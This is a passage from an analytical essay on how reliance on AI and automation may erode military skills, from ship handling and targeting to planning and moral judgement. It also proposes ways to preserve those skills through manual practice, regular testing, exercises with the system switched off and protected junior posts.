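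Poor training is a more likely explanation than automation. In 2003 the Navy replaced months of school for new surface officers with computer-based study aboard ship. Technology did contribute to the McCain collision, but the crew had never properly learned the new touchscreen controls. They misunderstood the controls and thought they had lost the ability to steer. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Navy's training and oversight.

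Repairing such a weakness takes a long time. Navy officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it could take 16 years or more to know whether better training had produced captains who handle ships well, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness*. GAO also found that the Navy had no plan to make the spot checks routine. Whatever causes a skill to be lost, a navy that doesn't test for it regularly may first learn of the loss from an accident.

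### Targeting

Targeting staff decide what to attack, confirm what it is, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that this career field had withered over two decades. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. According to The Decoder, he blames the military's focus on counterterrorism, not AI. The timing supports him, because the Pentagon only launched Project Maven in 2017.

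A counterterrorism team may spend weeks following one insurgent leader, but a war against a state requires a different kind of targeting, by people who can keep track of thousands of bases, bridges and depots and notice when one has become a school. The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Shanahan's account is his own recollection and includes no staffing figures, but it is consistent with the uncorrected record at Minab.

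AI could still make this decline harder to reverse. A shortage of targeting staff makes software attractive, and the software makes it easier to leave the posts empty. After the Minab strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Such checks may well catch outdated records that overworked people miss. But if the command relies on them instead of rebuilding the targeting profession, its remaining specialists will get less practice at checking intelligence themselves. This is a prediction, and no public evidence yet shows it happening.

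### Intelligence analysis

The most useful public figures on image analysis come from tests by the 18th Airborne Corps. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in 2024 human analysts identified 84 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 60 per cent for Maven. The software has probably improved since, but Kane and Chaudhry note that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed, widened or reversed. If an army let its analysts' skill fade while they were still better than the software, it would lose its more accurate source of image analysis.

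No public study seems to have tested whether military analysts read images or intercepts worse after years of using AI. The civilian evidence, including the colonoscopy studies, is mixed. Washington Technology reported that people using language models in the Wharton research on "cognitive surrender" spent less and less time scrutinising the results. An analyst who did the same would get less practice, but might still be able to examine a report properly when told to. The analyst who passed on the false report about the Chinese ship may have had the necessary skills but not used them.

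In August 2026, Emelia Probasco, a co-author of *Beyond Targeting*, published a broader essay in Foreign Affairs. It examines how the military's growing use of AI could affect human judgement and decision-making, according to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026). One of her concerns is that leaders cut staff because they expect AI to save labour.

Such cuts can do damage whether or not the savings arrive. If the savings don't arrive, the remaining analysts have more work and less time to check the software. If they do, fewer people do the work by hand and newcomers have fewer people to learn from, which is easy to miss because output holds up. However, a decline in judgement is harder to document than a cut in posts, and Probasco's title presents the hollowing out as something AI "could" do.

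### Staff planning

Officers may learn to plan partly because planning is slow. David Guthrie calls this slow work "productive struggle" in an article for The Cove that warns of officers who merely supervise AI outputs. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) argues that before AI, producing a coherent plan took so much labour that staffs had to dwell on its difficult parts. A language model produces a coherent plan at once, so a staff can brief it before anyone has decided which objective matters most.

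The closest thing to military evidence comes from two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025, described in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026). In one, officers on a course for army headquarters staff played a wargame set in the Pacific. The organisers discouraged them from using AI at the outset because of what had happened in earlier experiments. As soon as the officers could use it, they asked for solutions from Donovan, a system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network.

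Donovan's first plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The team built on it and took about thirty minutes to notice the problem. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In the other exercise, students on a basic course for army strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the system failed to prompt creative thought and that such models can't reason about situations without precedent. The omission isn't enough to support that conclusion, because the scenario didn't mention Taiwan either, and the lead facilitator had noticed students leaving it out ever since it faded from the news. The students also settled on a much less aggressive policy than the AI first recommended, so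 they did not simply adopt its answer.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It shows one team anchoring on a bad plan, meaning that the first proposal they saw influenced their later thinking too much. Their warning that regular users' critical thinking will erode is a forecast, because neither exercise measured unaided skill before and after a period of using AI.

Denzel's own experience suggests the opposite. He and other planners at US Forces Japan used language models, including Anthropic's Claude within Maven, in real campaign planning. The headquarters handles military readiness, relations with Japan and diplomacy at the same time. The planners had the models describe its mission in several ways, each organised around one main purpose. Every version looked convincing, but each distorted a different part of the headquarters' work.

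The planners compared the failures and concluded that no single purpose would fit. They advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. Here the AI seems to have given experienced people more occasions to use their judgement, because new versions were so easy to produce.

Denzel, a graduate of the Army's advanced planning school, could see where those versions failed, but a lieutenant who had never built a plan by hand might not have. He also writes that he has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations as a substitute for a decision. His article is a participant's account and contains no measurements, but it suggests that the same tool may give an expert practice in using judgement and let a beginner avoid developing any.

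### How an organisation loses a skill nobody has forgotten

Suppose an intelligence branch has 20 expert analysts who each stay ten years, so two leave every year. It also has 40 juniors who each serve four years, so ten finish every year. One in five of those becomes an expert, which is enough to replace the two who leave.

The branch now buys an AI system and cuts the junior posts to ten. Only 2.5 juniors finish each year on average, and they supply one new expert every two years. After a year the branch still has 18 or 19 experts and looks healthy. After ten years all the original experts have gone, and about five newer ones remain. Yearly tests of each analyst would not have revealed this loss, because nobody's skill has faded.

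When armed forces lose their experts in a skill, they also lose the people who could teach it. The Navy could restore celestial navigation after a gap of about a decade because many serving officers had already learned it. If the gap had lasted a whole career, the Navy would have had to look for teachers elsewhere. For a skill that only armed forces use, such as estimating the civilian harm from a particular bomb, there may be no teachers elsewhere.

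An organisation can lose expertise much faster by closing the office that holds it than through automation. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian casualties through measures such as real-time maps of where civilians are. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025, months before the war with Iran. Automation did not cause the closure. The programme's former staff presumably know as much as before, but commanders can no longer call on them as a team.

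Expertise can also move to a contractor. The sociologist Harry Braverman, whose 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* made deskilling a standard idea, described a similar shift, in which managers and engineers took over knowledge that craftsmen had once held. According to *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023), Braverman was concerned less with a society's total stock of skill than with who controlled it. In the factories he described, the knowledge stayed within the firm, but when an army buys targeting software, much of the knowledge of how the work gets done may belong to another organisation.

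Kane and Chaudhry describe several signs of this dependence:

- The Pentagon relies on its suppliers' own benchmarks to judge their AI models.
- Its contracts often don't give it the right to train AI on data from its own operations.
- In May 2025 the defence secretary cut the staff of the main office for operational testing roughly in half and allowed seven days to do it. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.
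- The unit responsible for AI governance began to build clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), a review of Anthony King's book *AI, Automation, and War*, describes such ties as part of a wider merger between Silicon Valley and the defence industry. Depending on a software company also has advantages, since it may employ better engineers than an army could attract. But the army may lose the ability to tell whether the product works. It would then be in the same position, on a larger scale, as the Patriot crews who were trained to trust a system they did not understand.

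### Vallor's argument about moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to ethics. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) begins with Aristotle's view that people become honest or brave by repeatedly acting that way. Besides good intentions, a person needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires and to act on it. For example, an officer with practical wisdom would notice that a strike within the rules is still wrong because the people near the target are fleeing.

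Her argument then has four steps:

1. People gain practical wisdom only through repeated practice, at first under the guidance of someone who already has it.
2. Automation takes over the decisions that provide this practice, or leaves a human supervisor too little time to think about them.
3. Soldiers will therefore fail to develop the moral skills that the use of force requires.
4. Supervisors who lack those skills will not be qualified to overrule the machine.

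The fourth step is the moral version of Bainbridge's problem with automated plants. Vallor's example is an officer who must approve counterattacks by an automated cyber defence system. To judge whether a counterattack is proportionate, the officer needs experience of making such decisions, but the system now makes them all. Vallor doubts that simulators could provide that experience, because simulated decisions lack the moral weight of real ones.

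Most of the paper concerns autonomous weapons, but Vallor also discusses software that only advises, such as an algorithm from West Point that ranks members of a terrorist network by their value as targets. She asks what moral skill officers would still exercise, and in what actions, if they came to rely on such rankings.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, apply this argument to today's decision support systems. Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School. They argue that people form habits whether they deliberate or defer, so a commander who accepts one recommendation after another is forming a habit of deferring. That habit could harm the commander's judgement even if every recommendation were right. They don't oppose using AI, and they say an officer who routinely ignored a helpful tool would lack prudence. *Lethal Autonomous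 Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) takes a darker view of autonomous weapons, arguing that killing becomes routine and its victims cease to seem human.

### Does moral skill come from fighting?

The first step is the most doubtful. Hovd objects that most modern soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it. If war were the only place to learn military virtue, hardly anyone would have it. He argues that soldiers bring their moral character with them and learn to apply it in a new setting.

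Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who tried to stop the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968 by landing between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops. Vallor has also cited Thompson as a model. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a family that valued integrity and opposed racism, and to his years in the Boy Scouts and the Episcopal Church. He adds that if only people with experience of war could judge it, elected civilians would have no basis for overseeing their armed forces.

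This objection is stronger against a claim about courage than against one about targeting. A good upbringing may give an officer the will to refuse an unlawful order, but it doesn't teach how to weigh the value of a command post against the lives of the civilians living above it, or which questions to ask about an estimate of civilian harm. Targeting staff may face such questions many times a day, so they get the repetition that Hovd says combat soldiers lack, and AI decision support would reduce that practice.

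Practice in killing can also damage people. *A Taste of Armageddon* treats moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's values, as a deterioration of character. On that view, taking some people out of lethal decisions might protect their judgement. Vallor could reply that the practice she means includes guidance and correction, which many soldiers in combat never get. But then automation would remove something valuable only where armed forces had provided that kind of practice.

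### Could AI give people more time for moral questions?

Vallor herself allows for "upskilling". She suggests that AI could point out morally important features of a battlefield, or show soldiers how well their past decisions met the standards they are supposed to uphold. *Military AI: Angel of our Better Nature or Tool of Control?* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) also discusses AI that coaches soldiers in battlefield ethics, or even enforces it.

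Whether AI frees commanders' attention depends on how they use the time it saves. Suppose an officer spends 50 minutes assembling facts about each proposed strike and 10 minutes weighing the harm to civilians, and so can review eight proposed strikes in an eight-hour shift. An AI system then cuts the time spent assembling facts to 5 minutes.

| Strikes per shift | Minutes per strike | Minutes left to weigh harm in each | Total minutes of weighing |
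|---|---|---|---|
| 8, without AI | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| 8, with AI | 60 | 55 | 440 |
| 32, with AI | 15 | 10 | 320 |
| 96, with AI | 5 | 0 | 0 |

At 32 strikes, the officer would get four times as much practice as before if they still did the weighing themselves, but at 96 they would get none. The same software could therefore build moral skill or remove the chance to develop it. The officer would also get little practice at any pace if the system supplied a judgement that the harm was acceptable.

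### Is unaided human conduct worth preserving?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines free of fear, anger and vengefulness might one day behave better than soldiers. The human baseline in war is low. In a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating them. Those who had seen a lot of combat were nearly twice as likely to report doing so, which counts against the idea that war teaches restraint, although the survey can't show that combat was the cause.

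Vallor accepts that fewer civilian deaths would count heavily in favour of machines, but she argues that moral skill has value of its own. In her view, people would regret the loss of handicraft even if factories made equally good furniture, and the loss of moral skill would be far worse. Without it, she argues, nothing would separate a professional soldier from a mercenary. This is hard to accept as a reason to tolerate more civilian deaths, since civilians under bombardment would surely prefer the more accurate machine.

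Her practical point is stronger. Rules of engagement can't prevent a disaster if nobody in the chain of command knows how to apply them in an unexpected case. Arkin's comparison is also of limited use for decision support, because an officer still makes the decision and the machine's lack of anger doesn't make that officer calmer. The relevant comparison is between people with AI advice and people without it.

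### Has anyone measured the loss?

No published study seems to have measured moral deskilling in an armed force. Vallor wrote in 2013 that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. In 2026, Ringquist and Thompson described Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza but declined to judge whether it had deskilled the leaders involved. Hovd's paper is also conceptual. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* questions whether deskilling is the right concept for analysing the problem.

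Neither of the existing experiments compared people's unaided moral judgement before and after a period of relying on AI. The Australian shooting study tested the immediate effect of AI labels on decisions, and the American cadets who worked with a robot for months faced their moral dilemma only at the end.

Moral judgment is hard to test, partly because many moral questions have no agreed answer, but some parts of the skill can be scored. Researchers could test whether officers notice a clinic beside a target, ask how old the imagery is, or see that waiting until night would spare a crowd. They could then compare officers who had worked with AI for a year with officers who had not.

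Such a test would still miss the loss that Hovd considers most likely, a loss of skill in military leadership. He points to American drone strikes under President Obama, which government lawyers defended by arguing that using a drone did not make an attack unlawful. But because drones were cheap and put no pilot at risk, the United States could use them on a much larger scale, and whole communities lived under constant threat from the air. An operator who judged each strike carefully would not have seen that wider effect.

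Strictly speaking, those leaders had not lost an ability. Technology had changed their institution's capabilities faster than they learned to judge them. Software that speeds up targeting as much as Maven does creates the same problem, because people who review each target, however skilled, are not judging whether the campaign as a whole does too much harm.

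## How can armed forces keep the skills they need?

Armed forces can keep a skill by having people practise it without the software, but practice takes time from other work. They have to choose which skills to keep, then test people often enough to notice any loss before a war. The US Army's artillery school has brought back manual methods it once cut, and American airlines have to train their pilots to fly by hand. Neither programme provides good evidence of how much practice is enough.

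### Which skills are worth keeping?

Once software can do a task, five things determine whether people should still practise it: how much harm would result if nobody could do it; how likely the software is to be jammed, withdrawn or wrong; how fast the skill fades; how long it takes to relearn; and whether people need the skill to check the software.

Artillery crews normally get their aiming instructions from a computer, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System. They can also work these out by hand with charts, pins, protractors and books of firing data. According to the U.S. Army's *Last line of defense*, a skilled chart operator needs just under a minute and the computer a few seconds, so operators rarely do the job outside exercises. The table compares this skill with putting an analyst's notes into a standard report format, which a language model can also do.

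| Question | Aiming a howitzer by hand | Formatting a report |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody can do it? | The guns stop, or shells land in the wrong place | Reports are late or untidy |
| Could the software fail? | Yes, especially under jamming or cyberattack | Yes, for the same reasons |
| How fast does the skill fade? | Probably fast, since it depends on remembered steps and arithmetic | Probably fast |
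| How long does it take to relearn? | About two weeks of lessons | Perhaps an hour with a template |
| Do people need it to check the software? | Yes | No |

An army should keep the first skill and can afford to lose the second, as long as it keeps the judgement that used to accompany report writing. The analyst who passed on the false claim about the Chinese ship needed to ask where the claim came from, and knowing how to lay out a report by hand would not have helped.

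Whether a unit can relearn a skill in time depends on how much warning it gets. Two weeks is short if war is two months away, but jamming can begin without notice. According to Defense.info, systems such as Maven need a network, data, computing power and steady electricity, which enemies attack first. An army could also lose its software in a dispute with a supplier. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted access to its Claude model.

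Trying to preserve every skill would also do harm, because it would crowd out new ones. Randolph, who manages the Army's course for new artillery lieutenants, writes in *How FA BOLC is Transforming in Contact* that the course spends one hour on the threat from small drones. Randolph blames a lack of drones, staff and money rather than the time spent on manual gunnery, but a course that kept every old method would have even less room for drones.

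A spare computer may also cost less than maintaining a human skill as a backup. If it can work without a network, it could keep the guns firing when the network is jammed, though it would not help if someone had entered the same wrong data into both computers. A unit doesn't need everyone to keep every skill. A few people who practise every month may serve it better than a hundred who practise once a year, provided there are enough of them to cover night shifts and casualties.

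### How to detect a loss

A unit has to test people before the software arrives, because it can't measure their original unaided skill afterwards. It also needs a comparison group, like the one in the hospital example. An army that plans to give an image classifier to six intelligence companies could first test all their analysts unaided, then give the classifier to three companies chosen at random and to the other three a year later. Every three months, the analysts in all six companies, including recruits who had joined since the first test, would take a new test with the software off.

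Small tests will miss a fall of a few percentage points in accuracy. An analyst who is right 85 per cent of the time could easily score anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent on 50 images. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 85 to 80 per cent, a unit needs about 900 answers in each test, which 30 analysts could provide by judging 30 images each. To compare that fall with the change in another group, it needs nearly twice as many answers from each group.

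In *Examining Operational Skill Decay* (2011), Holt, Schreiber and colleagues gave American F-16 pilots five days of simulated air combat, then retested 72 of them three or six months later. No mission result changed significantly. On five measures of how well pilots kept their distance from enemy aircraft, those retested after three months were 7 to 42 per cent worse, while those retested after six months were 23 to 59 per cent better, a pattern that forgetting alone would not produce.

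The researchers strongly suspect that some skill faded without their detecting it. By the end of the first week nearly every mission succeeded, so the test could not measure any skill beyond that level. Some pilots may have prepared for their return. All of them kept flying and training in between, and none completed the weekly activity log the researchers had asked for. Normal duties may instead have maintained the pilots' skills, which would be good news for the Air Force, but the researchers cannot tell without the logs. A better study would make the logs compulsory and use a test hard enough that no pilot gets a perfect score.

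People can also pass a familiar test without having the broader skill it is meant to test. *Flightpath Management* (2022), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for airlines, warns that pilots know many of the required hand-flying exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their real skill. It suggests less routine tasks, such as flying an approach by hand from 20 miles out without the usual aids. Tests for image analysts might similarly include new landscapes, bad weather or decoys.

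Armed forces also have to keep testing these skills. According to Navy Times' *Watchdog* (2019), the GAO warned in 2019 of a "multi-year gap" in the Navy's planned tests of ship handling, because some of the new assessments would not begin until fiscal year 2024. Units that follow CSET's advice to regularly renew their certification for AI systems could add a test with the system switched off.

### How often to practise

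Test results can show how often people need a refresher. Suppose an army finds that its analysts' average unaided accuracy, t months after training, is:

accuracy = 0.70 + 0.20 × 2^(−t/6)

Analysts start at 0.90. Their gain above 0.70 halves every six months, so they are at 0.80 after six months and 0.75 after a year. If the commander wants the average to stay at 0.85 or higher, the refresher is due when 0.20 × 2^(−t/6) falls to 0.15, which happens at t = 6 × log₂(4/3), or about 2.5 months.

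The table shows how much training time different standards would require for a branch of 40 analysts if each refresher took four hours and brought accuracy back to 0.90.

| Lowest acceptable average | Months between refreshers | Refreshers a year | Analyst hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.9 | 13 | 2,080 |
| 0.85 | 2.5 | 5 | 800 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 2 | 320 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 1 | 160 |

Raising the standard the last few points, from 0.85 to 0.88, adds 1,280 hours, well over half of one analyst's working year. The commander has to decide whether spending those hours on the higher standard would prevent more harm than spending them checking targets.

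An average of 0.85 also means that about half the analysts score below it. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, about one analyst in six would be below 0.85 even on the day training ends. A branch could give those analysts refreshers earlier than the others. The Air Force Research Laboratory's newsletter *Fight's ON!* (2020) describes software that sets such personal schedules. The laboratory and the American Heart Association tested it for two years on refresher training in cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Chest compressions are easier to score than an analyst's judgement, so an intelligence branch would need good test images before it could schedule refreshers this way.

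Existing rules mostly set one interval for everybody. The *Pilots* section on unusual flying situations in the US Code of Federal Regulations requires airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in a full flight simulator every 24 months, including slow flight and flying without reliable airspeed readings. They must practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US private pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments, which demands more thought. US Air Force nurses have had to demonstrate their wartime skills every 24 months, although medical skills tend to fade within three to six months without practice.

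On the invented curve, analysts who waited 24 months would fall to 0.71, close to the minimum. Airline pilots fly between their simulator sessions, which probably helps their skills last longer, so an army can't assume that an interval suited to pilots will also suit analysts who never read unlabelled images.

### Practice during ordinary work

The FAA guidance encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on normal flights, including the whole departure and arrival at least occasionally. Captains should choose when to do this, considering weather, traffic and fatigue. Pilots should also practise with different parts of the automation switched off, since a failure may disable only some of it.

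The FAA guidance advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. The guidance is based on accidents, incidents and flight data, which show that pilots' manual skills can deteriorate but not how much practice is needed to prevent this. Avoiding quotas is sound advice for a unit that hasn't measured how fast its skills fade. A unit that has measured this can better justify a minimum, and may need one because people who are always busy will keep putting practice off.

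After the collisions of 2017, the US Navy began tripling the ship-handling training that officers receive in their first three years, with help from two new simulator centres. The GAO found that the Navy had not arranged to evaluate the changes properly. More practice very probably helps, but the Navy could not say what the extra hours had achieved or how many it needed.

Analysts can practise during ordinary work by judging some images before the software's label appears. If an image takes one minute with the label and four without, doing this for a random 5 per cent of images adds 15 per cent to the total time. It also gives the unit a running record of unaided accuracy. Analysts may look less carefully when they know a label is coming, so the unit should sometimes withhold it until their answer is final.

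Earlier experiments tested how making a first judgement affects people's reliance on advice, not whether it preserves their skill over months. Making a first judgement probably helps more if analysts later learn what the object really was. If their only feedback is the software's label, they may learn to repeat its mistakes.

### Does alternating with the machine work?

Another option is for people to do the task by hand on some days and use the software on others. An experiment with 46 students gives some reason to doubt that this works. The students, who had never planned a flight, learned to calculate headings, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule until they got every practice question right. They then solved five sets of problems, two weeks apart. Everyone used the slide rule for the first and last sets. For the middle three, one group kept using the slide rule, one used an automated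 version, and one alternated between the two.

Accuracy fell from 70 to 50 per cent among students who always worked by hand, and from 77 to 37 per cent among those who had used the automated version. Among students who alternated between the two, it fell from 83 to 47 per cent, almost as much as in the automation group. Working by hand once a month seems to have protected them very little.

The alternating group had only 12 students, though, and its first score was the highest of any group, so it would probably have dropped somewhat anyway. The only significant difference was between the group that always worked by hand and the automation group. The students were also beginners who had just learned the task, and nobody told them which answers were wrong. Even those who always used the slide rule scored lower after the first set and never returned to their first score. Practice without feedback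 may keep a skill from getting worse, but this experiment gives no evidence that it improves the skill.

Doctors at the Polish colonoscopy centres also alternated, using AI on some days and working without it on others. Their detection rate without AI still fell, though a change in patients may have been the cause. A unit that alternates between working with and without its software should therefore keep testing people's skills rather than assume that alternating preserves them.

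### Learning by hand first

The US Army's artillery school is the fullest military example of teaching a manual method before the tool. Sheftick (2019), in *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'*, reports that around 2009 the school began teaching less manual gunnery because the computer had improved and was much faster. Then electronic warfare shut down systems in Crimea and Ukraine, and cyberattacks disabled automation at civilian firms. By 2019 the school had put manual methods back into its courses, from those for new soldiers to the one for colonels about to take command.

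New fire control soldiers now learn the mathematics and plot on maps before they use the computer. Updates on individual classes in Fort Sill's *13J Fire Control Specialist* describe a week of manual gunnery, then a week of exercises and a test, before students open their laptops. An instructor told Sheftick that without the chart, "you won't actually understand what the automated system is doing for you."

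Manual gunnery is worth teaching even if the computer never fails. A soldier who has worked out many firing solutions by hand has a rough idea of what the answer should be, and may notice when someone has typed in the wrong location. The soldier can do this without staying fast with the charts. An army that mainly wants soldiers to check the computer's answers could therefore teach the manual method thoroughly once and then have them practise rough estimates, which takes less time than maintaining full speed.

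The school's assistant commandant told Sheftick that the change had made soldiers and leaders more proficient, but this is the impression of an officer who helped run the programme, and the article gives no test scores. Nobody seems to have compared soldiers who learned by hand first with soldiers who started on the computer. Teaching soldiers to work by hand first could plausibly help, because in the experiments with programmers and students, people who let AI do the work while learning often did worse without it.

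Officer training has moved the same way. Randolph describes a revised exam in which each lieutenant must do every job in a fire direction centre alone, for both manual and automated missions. This prevents weaker students from relying on a stronger partner, although Randolph admits that the teaching has not fully caught up with the exam. The course also tried commercial AI tools for teaching gunnery, but security restrictions and inconsistent answers about Army doctrine limited their use.

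Staff officers may need to train in a similar order, first without AI and then with it. In an opinion piece for Modern War Institute, US Air Force major Amanda Collazo argues that military schools should restrict AI so that future leaders learn to think without it, but she does not report any trial of this. A complete ban would leave officers without practice at questioning the tools they will use. A staff course could have students plan by hand first and then look for faults in an AI's plan for the same problem, though this would take more time than either exercise alone.

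### Exercises with the system switched off

Field exercises can test whether a whole unit can carry on when its computers stop, which lessons can't do. Sheftick reports that the artillery school's field exercises now include such failures and that soldiers practise switching from the computer to charts. The Army has also raised its standards for manual gunnery and for working with failed systems. Lieutenants finish their course with Redleg War, a continuous 96-hour exercise that ends with gunnery tests under stress. Neither article reports how many units or students meet the standard.

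In exercises, the switch from the AI system to manual work deserves as much attention as the manual work itself. Suppose a headquarters processes 100 targets a day with its AI system and 20 by hand. If it turns the system off before the day's work begins, the exercise tests whether staff can process 20. If the system fails at noon with 50 targets half finished, staff also have to work out which of those targets someone has checked and where the latest information is. MITRE notes that soldiers have to stay ready for some tasks they may never do for real in their careers, so an exercise may be the only time they face this problem.

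Exercises should include partial failures too. When a screen goes blank, everyone knows to change methods, but the crew of the Gettysburg did not know that their identification equipment had stopped working. Organisers could cut the network while leaving old data on the screen, or stop one sensor feed without announcing it. Defense.info describes AI models that run directly on drones, vehicles and handheld terminals and can keep some functions working under jamming. Units with such models need to practise with only those functions, and also with none.

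The headquarters in the example loses 80 targets' worth of practice with its system on each day it trains without it, so running every exercise that way would be wasteful. A commander could switch the system off for one day in five, compare the staff's work that day with their work on the other four, and adjust how often it is off once the results show whether people need more practice without it.

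### Junior posts and instructors

Practice and exercises help only people who have a job in which to learn. In the previous section's invented intelligence branch, cutting 40 junior posts to ten eventually left it with about five experts instead of 20. The number of junior posts a branch has to protect is:

junior posts = new experts needed each year × years in a junior post / share of juniors who become experts

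If the branch needs two new experts each year, juniors spend four years in each post and one in five becomes an expert, it needs 40 junior posts (2 × 4 / 0.2). If better teaching doubled the share who become experts, 20 posts would be enough. If the AI system then left only enough ordinary work for ten juniors, the branch should budget for the other ten posts as a training cost. Otherwise someone will cut those posts because the people in them have little to do.

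Extra posts can also leave each person with too little practice. The US Navy commissions nearly twice as many surface officers each year as it needs for junior positions on ships, and these officers have to compete for time driving the ship, according to Military Times' *Why can't the Navy keep its surface warfare officers* (2021). A branch that protects its junior posts therefore has to count how many cases each person handles unaided, as well as how many people it employs.

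Longer careers in one speciality would give people more practice at the same task. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* explains that American surface officers have rotated through different departments since 1899, while French, Italian, Japanese and British officers stay in operations or engineering. In a GAO survey, four times as many surface officers thought specialised careers would prepare them better as preferred the present system. Most of them were giving an opinion about a career path they had never followed, and specialists may know less about the rest of the ship. The GAO recommended that the Navy routinely compare the alternatives, which it had not done regularly in over a century.

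Armed forces also need to retain instructors who know the manual methods. Staff Sergeant Rodrick Stone, one of the artillery instructors Sheftick interviewed, had joined when crews did everything by hand. The school could bring back manual gunnery after about ten years partly because it still had people like him. An army could keep a few such people in teaching posts, promote them at the same rate as officers and sergeants in the field, and have each train a successor before leaving. This would take some of its best people away from operational units, but it would need far more people to rebuild the skill after the last of these instructors had retired.
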